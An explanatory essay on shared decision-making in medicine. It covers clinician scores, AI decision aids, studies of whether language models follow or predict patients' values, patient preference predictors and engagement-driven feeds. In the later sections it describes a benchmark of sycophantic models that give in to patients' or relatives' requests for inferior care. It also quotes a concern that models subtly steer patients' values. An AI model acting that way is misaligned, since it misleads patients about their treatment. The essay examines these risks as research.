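*Assessing shared decision-making in clinical practice* (Bresser, Duarte-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) updated the evidence to 2025, covering 174 studies and almost 20,000 consultations. The average score on the original version of the scale was 25.1, or about one mark out of four for each behaviour, and scores ranged from 13.3 in trauma care to 47.8 for neurological conditions. The average was 31.8 on a newer five-item version, which focuses more on drawing out patients' preferences.

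Family doctors also score low, even though they often know their patients. In *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?*, Ubbink, Shamoun and colleagues (2025) found a median score of 16 among doctors without special training, and no improvement since the first study in 2003.

Low scores don't prove that patients got the wrong treatment. A doctor who has known a patient for years may not need to ask again what she cares about, and an observer with one recording can't tell whether the doctor already knows. The instruments also have weaknesses. Bresser and colleagues say that nobody knows how much the older score must change to show a meaningful improvement. NIHR Bristol BRC's *Review update provides go-to resource for shared-decision making questionnaires* describes an assessment of more than 100 instruments that measure how far clinicians and patients share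 decisions. None had sufficient evidence of quality, according to *The quality of instruments to assess the process of shared decision making*.

Patients can give a more favourable account than observers. *Shared Decision Making, Decision Aids and Patient Reported Outcome Measures* (Paudel, Bommineni and Ippolito, 2026) describes a survey of 200 people with an overactive bladder. 87% said they had been involved in decisions about treatment, but fewer than half said they had taken part in decisions to change, continue, stop or add a treatment. These were different patients from those in the recordings, so the results don't contradict each other. But a patient may honestly report that she was involved even if she has never heard of the alternatives.

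Training and decision aids change what clinicians do. In seven studies that Ubbink and colleagues pooled, such interventions raised family doctors' scores for shared decision-making by about 12 points. That is a large gain relative to a median of 16, but scores stayed in the lower half of the scale, and the studies didn't show whether the gain lasted.

More time may also help, though the evidence conflicts. Couët and colleagues found that longer consultations were associated with higher scores in eight of the 15 studies that tested for a link. Ubbink and colleagues found no such link among family doctors. Even if a link exists, causation could run either way, since a doctor who asks about a patient's life at home usually needs more time to hear the answer.

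Lack of access is a simpler obstacle. Paudel and colleagues found several decision aids for overactive bladder in the research literature, but none of the peer-reviewed ones was publicly available, so a hospital could read that an aid worked and still have no copy to give its patients.

### Doctors' guesses about what patients want

Clinicians who rarely ask about patients' preferences have to guess them. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) reports evidence on how accurate these guesses are. Doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but 7% did. They also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did.

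By their own answers, about two in five patients didn't rate living as long as possible as a top priority. If nearly every patient wanted the longest possible life, a program that ranked treatments by survival would rarely mislead anyone. The second comparison helps to explain why such a ranking can look harmless to the people who use it.

Paudel and colleagues describe three studies of overactive bladder in which doctors' priorities differed from patients', but not always in the same direction. In two, the doctors put safety ahead of effectiveness, and in the third they put effectiveness first. A program therefore couldn't correct for the difference by assuming that doctors are always too cautious or always too bold.

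Mulley and colleagues call a wrong guess about what a patient wants a preference misdiagnosis. In their illustration, Linda and Susan both have breast surgery they should not have had. Linda never had cancer, and the hospital immediately opens an inquiry when this is discovered. Susan, who is 78 and has heart failure, did have cancer. After her surgery, she meets a friend who chose hormone therapy because she expected to die of something else before the tumour caused trouble. Susan realises that she would have made the same choice, but nobody at the hospital finds out.

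Susan's case also suggests a reason why decision aids don't reduce regret. She regretted the operation only after she learned of the alternative from a friend. Many patients in her position never learn of it, so they would report no regret in a survey. An aid might spare some patients a treatment they would have regretted, while making others more aware of what they gave up. These effects could cancel out, leaving average regret unchanged even if more patients had the treatment that suited them.

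Better information changes some decisions. Mulley and colleagues cite a British trial in which women with abnormal menstrual bleeding received a decision aid and an interview about their preferences, and 38% of them had surgery, compared with 48% of the other women. In a Canadian trial on stable angina, a decision aid reduced the share of patients who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%.

The number of operations a patient decision aid prevents is a poor measure of its value. *Shared decision-making and patient decision aids in knee osteoarthritis* (2026) covers seven studies of treatment choice. Shared decision-making was associated with less interest in surgery in four studies, more in two and no difference in one. A good aid would probably increase demand among patients who had been too afraid of an operation that would help them. A health service that bought aids to save money would have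 reason to prefer the ones that discouraged surgery, whether or not patients were better off.

The evidence for misdiagnosis comes from people with a stake in decision aids, the proposed remedy. Mulley received fees and royalties for work on them, and Elwyn founded a group that develops them. But the clinicians' mistaken guesses are consistent with the laryngectomy study, where professionals also misjudged what their patients would give up.

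Mulley and colleagues want doctors to start with data on what similar patients have wanted, then check that first guess by talking with the patient. Knowing that only 7% of patients give top priority to keeping a breast would have corrected most of the doctors in their example. But it would also have led them to misjudge that 7%, so they would still need to ask each patient what she wants.

### Trials of aids that use AI

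An ordinary decision aid gives everyone the same figures, but a program can give each person an individual estimate. This is worth trying for knee replacement because the operation greatly relieves pain for some people and disappoints others.

Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) tested such an aid in *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, a randomised trial of 129 people with knee osteoarthritis at one American clinic. The aid combined educational material, questions about preferences and a machine learning program's estimate of how the patient would do after surgery. The comparison group received only the educational material.

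Patients who used the aid scored 20 points higher on a measure of decision quality and were more likely to say that the decision had been collaborative. After four to six months, their knee function scores were also slightly higher, by about 5 points out of 100. Consultations were about the same length in both groups.

Treatment matched preferences for 84% of patients with the aid and 73% without, a less clear improvement that could be due to chance in a trial of this size. Knee replacement rates were 23% with the aid and 12% without, which could also be due to chance. If the aid did lead to more operations, they might account for some of the improvement in function.

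The trial also can't show how much the AI contributed, because the comparison group received neither its prediction nor the questions about preferences. Being asked what they wanted may have helped patients more than the AI did. Di Palma and colleagues recommend that future trials compare an AI-assisted process with both usual care and a well-designed aid without AI. If the two aids worked equally well, a clinic could use the simpler one and wouldn't need to check whether the predictions suited its own patients.

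Few studies have come close to that design. Di Palma and colleagues summarise two systematic reviews. One, on AI in planning care with patients, found 39 publications up to March 2024, including trials, tests of predictive models, interviews, conceptual papers and study protocols. These were too different in kind to combine into an estimate of overall effect.

The other review covered 26 studies of what patients and clinicians thought of AI-enabled decision aids. Patients often found them understandable and useful. Clinicians worried about outdated information, missing risk factors, bias, and too much or too little treatment. Both groups could be right about the same program, because a patient who finds an explanation clear usually can't tell if it leaves out a drug she takes.

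Surgical clinics have used language models mainly to write and edit text. In *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues (2026) searched for research published up to July 2026. They found the best evidence for conventional interactive tools, which improved understanding in 11 of 13 cases in one review. Direct evidence on language models in surgical consent came only from simulations and document analyses.

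In one of those analyses, GPT-4 rewrote consent forms from 15 American medical centres and lowered the median reading level from a university student's to about a 14-year-old's. But ease of reading is a proxy for understanding, and a text can become easier to read by losing content. In a Korean study, a language model edited information about liver surgery. The sentences became shorter and two readability scores improved, but reviewers gave the descriptions of risk lower marks. None of these studies tested whether patients understood their options better or made better decisions.

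People's satisfaction with a consent discussion also depends on who they think is speaking. In a British experiment with imaginary cases, 87.6% of participants judged consent valid when AI had supported it, but only 59.5% were satisfied with the exchange. When the researchers attributed the same exchange to a junior doctor or a surgeon, satisfaction rose above 93%. Because the information was identical, a clinic that judged its consent process by satisfaction would learn more about people's feelings towards AI than about what they had understood.

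AI might also help indirectly by reducing clinicians' paperwork. Di Palma and colleagues describe a trial, involving 238 physicians, of two programs that listen to consultations and write the notes. One program reduced the time spent on notes, while the other made no significant difference. Some of the notes contained clinically important errors. Any benefit to patients from saved time depends on whether the clinic uses it for longer conversations or more appointments.

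### Patients as co-designers

All these aids reach patients after a developer has chosen what the program predicts. The survival ranking and the cost algorithm show that this choice can matter more than anything that happens in the consultation. Patients could help choose the outcomes before anyone builds the model, as Khan and colleagues proposed.

A small pilot in 2026 partly did this by having 11 people with heart failure redesign a risk tool. A group of that size is good at finding common problems. If a quarter of all patients would have trouble with some feature of a tool, the chance that at least one of 11 randomly chosen patients would do so is 1 − 0.75¹¹, or about 96%. If only one patient in twenty would, the chance falls to 43%, so a small group will miss many of the less common needs.

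Eleven people can't show how common a preference is. If six of them wanted the tool to predict time in hospital and five wanted it to predict survival, the share of all patients who agree with the six could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Volunteers aren't a random sample either. People with severe heart failure may be too breathless or tired to attend a workshop, and they may care about different things from those who can. Showing that a redesigned tool leads to better decisions would take a trial comparing it with the old one.

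Interviews can reveal what a developer has overlooked before there is anything to redesign. Di Palma and colleagues describe a study in which 18 patients, eight health professionals and eight developers discussed a program that predicts depression after childbirth. Participants could accept that the program predicted risk without knowing what a given threshold meant or what to do next. They wanted a professional to explain the result and someone to be clearly responsible for following it up, neither of which a more accurate prediction would have provided.

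Patients who help design a prediction program don't have to agree on a single target. A heart failure program could predict survival, days in hospital and the ability to climb stairs, and each patient could decide with a doctor which matters most. The patients who helped design it would choose which outcomes it covers without ranking them for everyone else. If they join only after the developer has collected the data, however, they can improve the screen's wording and layout but can't add an outcome that nobody recorded, such as the ability to climb stairs.

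## Whether AI systems can follow or predict a patient's values

Patients seldom help choose what a program predicts, but anyone can type a preference into a general-purpose language model. If the model's advice changes to fit that preference, it may already do part of what McDougall wanted from a value-flexible system. Some ethicists propose software that predicts what patients want when they can't say it themselves.

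### How far a stated preference changes the advice

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Sanjay Basu (2026) gave four language models the same two clinical cases with different statements from the patient. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. The cases came from 98,759 notes about people on Medicaid, US public insurance for people with low incomes. Software picked out 69 notes in which preferences seemed to matter and turned them into 22 short cases, and Basu used two of these.

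Each model read each case in 13 versions. One version said that the patient had stated no preferences. The other 12 each added a sentence about the patient's values, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". These sentences formed six opposing pairs, one on each of these subjects: length or quality of life, risk, cost, the burden of treatment, natural or conventional treatment, and how much the patient wanted to decide for herself. With two cases and four models, there were 104 trials.

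The models rated how aggressive their own advice was, from 1 to 5. Basu recorded each model's rating when the patient stated no preference and how far the rating moved when the patient stated one. For the eight of 12 statements that had an expected direction, Basu recorded whether the rating moved that way. Basu also recorded how often each model reported that it had acknowledged the patient's values.

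| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average shift in points | Statements with the expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.62 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.71 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.52 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.10 | 8 of 8 |

Whenever a patient stated a preference, all four models reported acknowledging it. Basu contrasts this with the modest shifts in the models' advice, which were 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible four. The article's text mistakenly gives these shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum. The correct range is 13% to 27%, which agrees with the article's table.

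The statements could justify an average shift of at most 33%, so 27% is close to the maximum. Four of the statements called for more aggressive treatment, four for less and four for neither. A model whose usual advice rates 2 can move up by three points or down by one. If it moved all the way in the direction each statement called for, and otherwise did not move, its average shift would be (4 × 3 + 4 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 12 = 1.33 points, or 33% of four points. The result is the same for any starting point. DeepSeek-R1 therefore moved almost as far as the statements could justify, while Gemini 3 Pro moved less than half as far.

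The other three models did not change their advice as expected for two or three of the eight statements. Some of these expectations are debatable. For example, Basu expected more aggressive advice for a patient who prefers conventional medicine, but a model that already recommends conventional treatment would not need to change its advice.

The acknowledgements prove little, because Basu told the models to include any stated preferences in their reasoning and then report in a true-or-false field whether they had acknowledged them. A model could score 100% just by filling in the field as asked.

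The ratings are weak evidence too, because the models scored themselves and no clinician checked the scores. A model might switch to a gentler treatment and still rate it 3. Basu ran each version only once and calls the study a pilot. Neither case was a clear choice between a longer life and a better one, and chest discomfort may need urgent tests regardless of the patient's values.

Basu also tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions on the heart case. Telling the model to score each treatment against several criteria raised the number of statements with the expected effect from four of eight to five, as did telling it to report its usual leanings first. Asking it to list the patient's values before making a recommendation slightly reduced the average shift. None of the differences was statistically significant. A clinician can check more directly whether a patient's statement affects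 the advice by asking twice, with and without the statement, and comparing the recommendations.

### Priorities inferred from choices

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied what models choose instead of relying on self-ratings. Their test, ValuePrism, consists of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. Two physicians reviewed every case. The researchers then gave the dilemmas to 12 models and 25 American physicians. They released the study in May 2026 and revised it in November, changing its title and emphasis.

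The test uses four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's choices), beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Tags on each recommendation show which values it favours. In a case about holding a psychiatric patient, for example, one option favours beneficence and nonmaleficence, and the other favours autonomy and justice.

A single choice reveals little about someone's priorities, because a doctor who picks the second option might care about autonomy, justice or both. But the options favor different combinations of values across the 50 cases, so a statistical model can estimate the weights that best explain all of a doctor's choices and express them as shares of 100%. A doctor who nearly always sides with autonomy when it conflicts with another value will get a high share for autonomy.

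Even on cases that sharply divided physicians, each language model gave almost the same answer every time. When the researchers stopped telling the models that they had to choose, about 99% of the responses still recommended one of the two options.

This consistency matters when many patients use the same model. Suppose the 25 physicians split 13 to 12 on a case. A patient who consulted two of them at random would have a 52% chance of hearing both views. If she asked one model twice, she would almost certainly get the same view. Its explanation would probably mention the other view, since the models usually discussed values favouring both options before choosing one.

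The models differed from each other about as much as the physicians did, so asking a second model might be more useful than asking the first one again. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the physicians' combined priorities than nearly all the individual physicians were. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a weight of between 6.1% and 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. The cases state what the patient or the family wants, so a model that gives autonomy so little weight will often recommend something else.

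The researchers also rewrote the value-laden sentences in the cases and tested three of the models on the new versions. Repeating the original cases changed 3% of the decisions, rewording the sentences without changing their meaning changed fewer than 9%, and reversing the values changed 23%. Chandak and colleagues take this as evidence that the models respond to values and not just to wording. But about three-quarters of the recommendations stayed the same when the values were reversed. In some of those cases, the medical facts may have justified the same answer either way.

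The reliability of the weights depends on the physicians' tags, and physicians agreed on 59% of those. Their score was 0.527 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers recalculated the weights with a second set of physicians' tags, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only two kept the same order for all four values. The models' distances from the physicians changed much less. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that GPT-5.2's priorities differed from the panel's, but any model's top value is less certain. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, and another panel might have weighed autonomy differently.

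Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, studied a trade-off in diabetes. They gave five commercial models pairs of invented blood-sugar records for people with type 1 diabetes and asked which showed better control. They compared the models' rankings with two standard measures. Time in range is the share of the day that blood sugar spends within set limits. The Glycemia Risk Index also accounts for how bad clinicians consider different high and low levels.

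Newer models matched the index more closely than older ones did. But some still weighted mildly low blood sugar against mildly high blood sugar differently from the index, and average agreement had concealed this. A lorry driver may fear low blood sugar because it could make him faint at the wheel, while someone whose father went blind from diabetes may fear high blood sugar. The clinicians' index gives both of them the same ranking, so matching it perfectly would not ensure that a model's advice was right for each of them.

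### Tests of later models

Developers have since released successors to the main models in both studies, and Chandak and colleagues describe their results as observations of particular versions. More recently, researchers have mostly studied different questions.

*PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents that deal directly with patients and grades them partly on whether they respect patients' preferences. An agent should follow a patient's wishes about, for example, which specialist to see and when. If her first choice isn't available, the agent should explain why and let her choose among the alternatives. This is useful, but following a scheduling request is much easier than working out what a patient would give up for six more months of life.

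In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), models put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. A patient might reasonably want an adviser with the opposite priority, although a committee setting a budget might not. GPT-4.1 generated the cases, and the researchers haven't yet compared the models' choices with those of patients, families or specialists.

A model can also follow preferences too readily. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) presents a test of sycophancy, language models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Each case has a reference action and an inferior alternative. The user, either the patient or the patient's adult child, asks for one of the two or states no preference. In some versions the user also stresses practical difficulties, appeals to beliefs about responsible care, or expresses fear or guilt. Each case has 13 versions.

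A change of advice that counts as success in Basu's experiment could count as failure in this one, depending on why the alternative is inferior. If the alternative is worse at achieving what the patient wants, a model that gives in is misleading her. If it is inferior only because it shortens life, and she would accept that to stay at home, the model is right to change its advice. It also matters who is speaking. A son who says that his mother wouldn't want surgery is giving evidence about her wishes, but if he says he couldn't cope with her recovery, he is describing his own situation.

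### Labels for a model's values

A 2026 paper in *NEJM AI* proposed that clinical AI carry a "Values In the Model" label, somewhat like a food nutrition label. According to the University of Minnesota Consortium's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, Isaac Kohane led the project and also worked on ValuePrism and the growth-hormone case. The idea developed at a September 2025 conference whose supporters included Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Palantir (HMS Center for Bioethics, 2025).

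*Clinical AI needs visible value labels* proposes a label on which developers would disclose whether they had built a system to take a particular viewpoint, such as that of a hospital that earns more when it provides more care. Independent tests would show whether the system leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment, and how it weighs autonomy against preventing harm. The label would separate decisions about money and resources from decisions about what is best for one patient.

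The tests would use a large library of cases that patients, clinicians, insurers and others would also answer. A label could then show that a system usually agrees with most insurers and disagrees with most patients. One case concerns a young woman in hospital with heart complications from anorexia, who refuses the supplements she needs. When clinicians were asked whether to place a feeding tube against her will, 47% put her autonomy first and 53% put preventing harm first. The answers of 14 language models were also divided.

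Basu's results suggest that one score per model would not be enough, since GPT-5.2's advice scored 4 in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. A label would also go out of date with each new version of the model. If the label showed a model's top value, half of the ValuePrism models might need a different label when other physicians tagged the cases.

Labels would deal with McDougall's complaint that a system's values are hidden, but a patient who learns that her hospital's software favours aggressive treatment may have no other software to use. She would benefit more from knowing how much the advice changes once she states a preference. A label could include that too, and Basu's second and third measures are early attempts to quantify it.

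### Choosing what kind of doctor a model imitates

Some researchers would let patients choose how a model deals with them. BMJ's *The doctor will speak as you prefer?* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played the Emanuels' four kinds of doctor: paternalistic, informative, interpretive and deliberative.

The experiment shows that a model can imitate each style, but not that patients make better decisions with the style they prefer. A patient who chooses the paternalistic doctor asks for a clear instruction without saying whether it should favour a long life or a comfortable one, so the model will presumably favour whichever it usually does. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro might then give her different instructions.

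The interpretive version looks best suited to people who work out their preferences in conversation, and a model has unlimited time for questions. But these people are also the easiest to influence. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson warn, in a passage that Basu quotes, that language models may end up "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies". A human doctor can do that too, but a popular model that did so would affect everyone who uses it rather than the patients of one practice.

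### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia can't tell a doctor or a model what she values. If she left no instructions, doctors in most American states turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who has to decide as she would have. Ethicists call this substituted judgement.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked their surrogates to predict the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the predictions were correct about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found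 that physicians did worse than surrogates.

The researchers then tried a rule that used no information about the individual. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise would not. In the scenarios where they could apply it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68%.

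Overall accuracy can make predictions look better than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 pairs of patients and surrogates considered a drug that dissolves clots after a stroke. The surrogates were right 96% of the time, because almost every patient wanted the drug. Five patients would have refused it, and the surrogates identified only one of them. Predicting "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time without identifying any of the five. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well surrogates predict unusual wishes, even though the people who hold them have the most to gain from a good prediction.

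The evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict a patient's wishes better after discussing them with the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues found that explicit discussion did not improve surrogates' predictions. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which reports a median accuracy of 71%, includes two studies from the 1990s in which surrogates did better after hearing the patient discuss her preferences or values. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations may mainly reduce the number of surrogates who say they don't know. If so, some surrogates become more confident without becoming more accurate.

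### Software that predicts wishes

The crude rule of 2007 led to more elaborate proposals. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. The predictor would use large surveys to learn how treatment preferences vary with age, religion, education and similar characteristics, then estimate what a particular patient would want.

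*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first version built with machine learning. The researchers had data on 1,811 people in Switzerland, including whether they would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on the kind of information found in health records, and a third on richer information about personal preferences. The best model was 70.6% accurate, and all three were more accurate than the participants' own partners. As with the stroke drug, it would help to know how many of the people with the less common wish each model identified.

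Critics objected to predicting a person's wishes from the group she belongs to. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responded by proposing to train a language model on the person's own material, which could include emails, social media posts, health records, questionnaires and interviews. The researchers have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype.

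Cheng's *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that, in related experiments, GPT-4 predicted about 70% of people's choices between treatments. In one experiment its accuracy was 53% after five sample answers and 64% after ten, and further samples added little. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, point out that the earlier success came from data in which people's preferences were very similar. A model can do well on such data by learning what most people want.

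*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether models could predict individual differences in people's moral views about which patient should receive a transplant. Seeing 20 of a person's decisions hardly improved language models' predictions of that person's other decisions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions got 82% of the others right, so the examples contained information that the language models failed to use. These moral views may be easier or harder to predict than people's wishes about their own deaths.

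Training data can also misrepresent what patients want. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their expressed wishes only 30.2% of the time. A program trained on those orders would learn what hospitals did, which often differed from what patients wanted. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) adds that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than White patients to have an order against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust. A program might then predict that a Black patient wants resuscitation partly because other patients distrusted hospitals. The cost algorithm made a similar error when it treated low spending as a sign of good health.

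### The personalised predictor and its critics

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer the published criticisms of their proposal. Some critics think language models are too unreliable because rewording a question can reverse their answers. Earp and colleagues accept this but note that framing affects people too. They also cite a study in which a model trained on interviews predicted people's attitudes and non-medical preferences with about 85% accuracy, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

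Other critics worry that people present themselves on social media as they would like others to see them. Earp and colleagues reply that people may do the same when they discuss their wishes with a doctor, for instance by stressing family or religion. They would prefer patients to choose in advance which data the system may use, and they suggest running it on a local computer so that private messages never leave the hospital or home.

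Nobody can check a prediction of what an unconscious patient would want. If doctors withhold treatment and she dies, she can't say whether that was what she wanted. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her views. Researchers therefore test both predictors and surrogates against healthy people's answers to imaginary cases. This allows a fair comparison between the two, but both could be equally wrong about what people want once they are ill.

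Critics also argue that the system would have to be far more accurate than relatives to justify its cost and risks. That standard seems too strict for a patient without relatives, because the decision may otherwise take no account of her wishes. A second source of information might also keep some surrogates from feeling that the decision rests on them alone. The case for the system is weaker when a relative is present and willing to decide. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) questions whether more data and more complex models will keep bringing predictions closer to patients' unknown wishes.

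The title of *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents a dilemma for the personalised predictor, or P4. In one version, the family doesn't need a prediction if the patient wrote down what she would want in a coma, because they can read it. If she never wrote about anything like that, the program has to guess from messages about other things, and may guess poorly.

An example from Earp and colleagues suggests a partial answer. After a stroke left a friend's father unable to communicate, John emailed the friend that he would never want to be kept alive in that state. John's family might never find that email among thousands, but software could find it and show it to them. They could then judge whether he meant it seriously and whether his condition is similar to the father's. Seeing the email may be more useful to them than a prediction that John has a 78% chance of refusing treatment.

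### An agent that learns from its user

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) had 15 people in Singapore train an AI agent running on GPT-4o to speak for them. All were over 40, and most had personal or family experience of serious illness. They told the agent which daily activities and goals mattered to them and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. For each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation and gave it feedback for the next round.

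The researchers report 86.7% agreement because, in 65 of 75 cases, participants said after reading the agent's reasons that its recommendation matched what they would want. The recommendation matched the choice they had made before reading those reasons in only 56 cases, or 75%. In the other nine of the 65 cases, the participant had chosen the opposite and then endorsed the agent's answer.

The training may have contributed little even to the 75% match rate. If the agent had given all 15 people the most popular answer in each situation (resuscitation in the first two, no resuscitation in the other three), it would have matched 53 of the 75 choices. With all the information about goals, pain and money, it matched only three more. The comparison uses hindsight, though, since nobody knew the most popular answers beforehand.

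In the nine changes of mind, some participants may have learned something from the agent's reasoning, as people do when they talk to a doctor. Others may have deferred to a confident explanation, like the clinicians who followed a biased model's recommendations about calling the police. Nine of the 15 participants also revised at least one stated preference between rounds, so the agent was predicting wishes that were still changing.

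Some participants wanted the agent to help them work out their preferences, while others imagined an advocate that would defend their wishes in a family dispute, or a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve. If a patient were unconscious, a prediction she might have corrected in the workshop would stand unless someone else challenged it.

### Correct predictions about people nobody asked

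*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would have decided in her present circumstances if she had been able to. The moral claim is that doctors should follow that decision. A more accurate predictor helps answer the question but does not support the moral claim.

Correctly predicting a patient's choice is not enough when the patient can speak for themselves. Suppose a program could predict with 99% accuracy whether Maya would agree to a biopsy. If the clinic booked one without asking her, she could reasonably complain even if she would have said yes, because the decision was hers to make.

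Unlike Maya, an unconscious patient can't be asked what she wants, so a prediction doesn't take away a decision she could otherwise make. The alternatives, such as a daughter's guess or a doctor's judgement, don't involve asking her either. If the choice is only between a better guess and a worse one, respect for the patient seems to favour the better one.

Two of the critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, argue that respect also requires a surrogate to understand and apply the reasons behind a patient's wishes, which takes a relationship with the patient. Earp and colleagues answer that it helps to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma even if nobody knows why. They are right that a wish can count even if its reasons are unknown, but reasons show when a wish no longer applies. If the grandfather refused long-term treatment only because he couldn't afford it, and his insurer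 has since agreed to pay, a program that has a record of his refusal but not the reason for it will give the wrong answer.

Patients may also care who decides. A woman might want her husband to choose even if a program would predict her wishes more accurately, because she trusts him or because he will have to live with the result. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest letting people state in advance whether they would prefer a surrogate or a prediction, so that patients would at least have been asked about the method, though not about the treatment.

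*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that 21 of 26 people with experience as surrogates liked the idea of a tool that predicts a patient's preferences. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not on what the patient would have chosen. Many participants wanted surrogates to control how a prediction affects the decision, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care.

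If patients form some of their preferences in conversation, there may also be no preference yet for a program to predict. Peter might have chosen surgery after one consultation and radiation after another. If he had lost consciousness before either, neither surgery nor radiation would have been a correct prediction, because he had not yet decided. Diane's doctor, who had known her for years, wrongly expected her to accept treatment for leukaemia, and he learned of his mistake only because she could tell him.

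Most people can speak for themselves long before such a decision arises. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a predictor could draft a patient's advance directive for her to correct while she still can. The directive would then have the patient's approval, which a prediction alone does not. But people may approve a draft too easily, as some of the nine participants who changed their minds may have done. A clinic could reduce this risk by asking for the patient's own answers first, as Sim and colleagues did, and discussing any differences with her before recording either version.

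## Whether users' clicks and ratings show what benefits them

A video service can observe its users making hundreds of choices a day, whereas software that predicts an unconscious patient's wishes has to work from old messages and questionnaires. The service ranks videos by what users will probably do next. Social media feeds work in a similar way, and no doctor or other professional goes through the ranked posts with the user. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or staying on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

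There is a good case for engagement metrics. Users produce the data by using the service, without filling in a questionnaire. Their choices are also better evidence of what they like than their words, because anyone can say they like documentaries but watching one takes an hour. And a platform that follows its users' choices doesn't have to decide whether documentaries are better for them than wrestling. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which people express in words.

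An engagement metric also avoids part of McDougall's complaint that Watson ranked treatments by the same value for every patient. Two people who follow the same accounts can get different feeds because they click on different things. But the metric still scores every feed by engagement, whether or not the user wants to spend more time on the feed.

People spend more time on ranked feeds than on chronological ones. *Bonsai* (2025) reports that when Meta tested roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Those users lost something only if the extra time had been good for them.

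### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps and wants more or hopes the host will move the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. Suppose that in the time a video takes, a viewer could do something else worth 1 to her. An average video is worth 3 to her reflective self, a net gain of 2. After each video there is a 10% chance that she has had enough, and then further videos are worth nothing to her. If she had only a reflective self, she would watch ten videos on average and gain 20.

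The impulsive self reacts faster. If a video appeals to it, she goes straight on to the next one before her reflective self can decide. Once she has had enough, each further video costs her the 1 she could have gained elsewhere. If p is the chance that a video has this pull, she watches an average of p/(1 − p) videos that her reflective self doesn't want:

Videos watched = 10 + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = 20 − p/(1 − p)

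| Chance that a video appeals to the impulsive self | Videos watched per visit | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises and benefit falls until, at 0.96, a visit would leave her worse off on average. Her reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, then stops opening it. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

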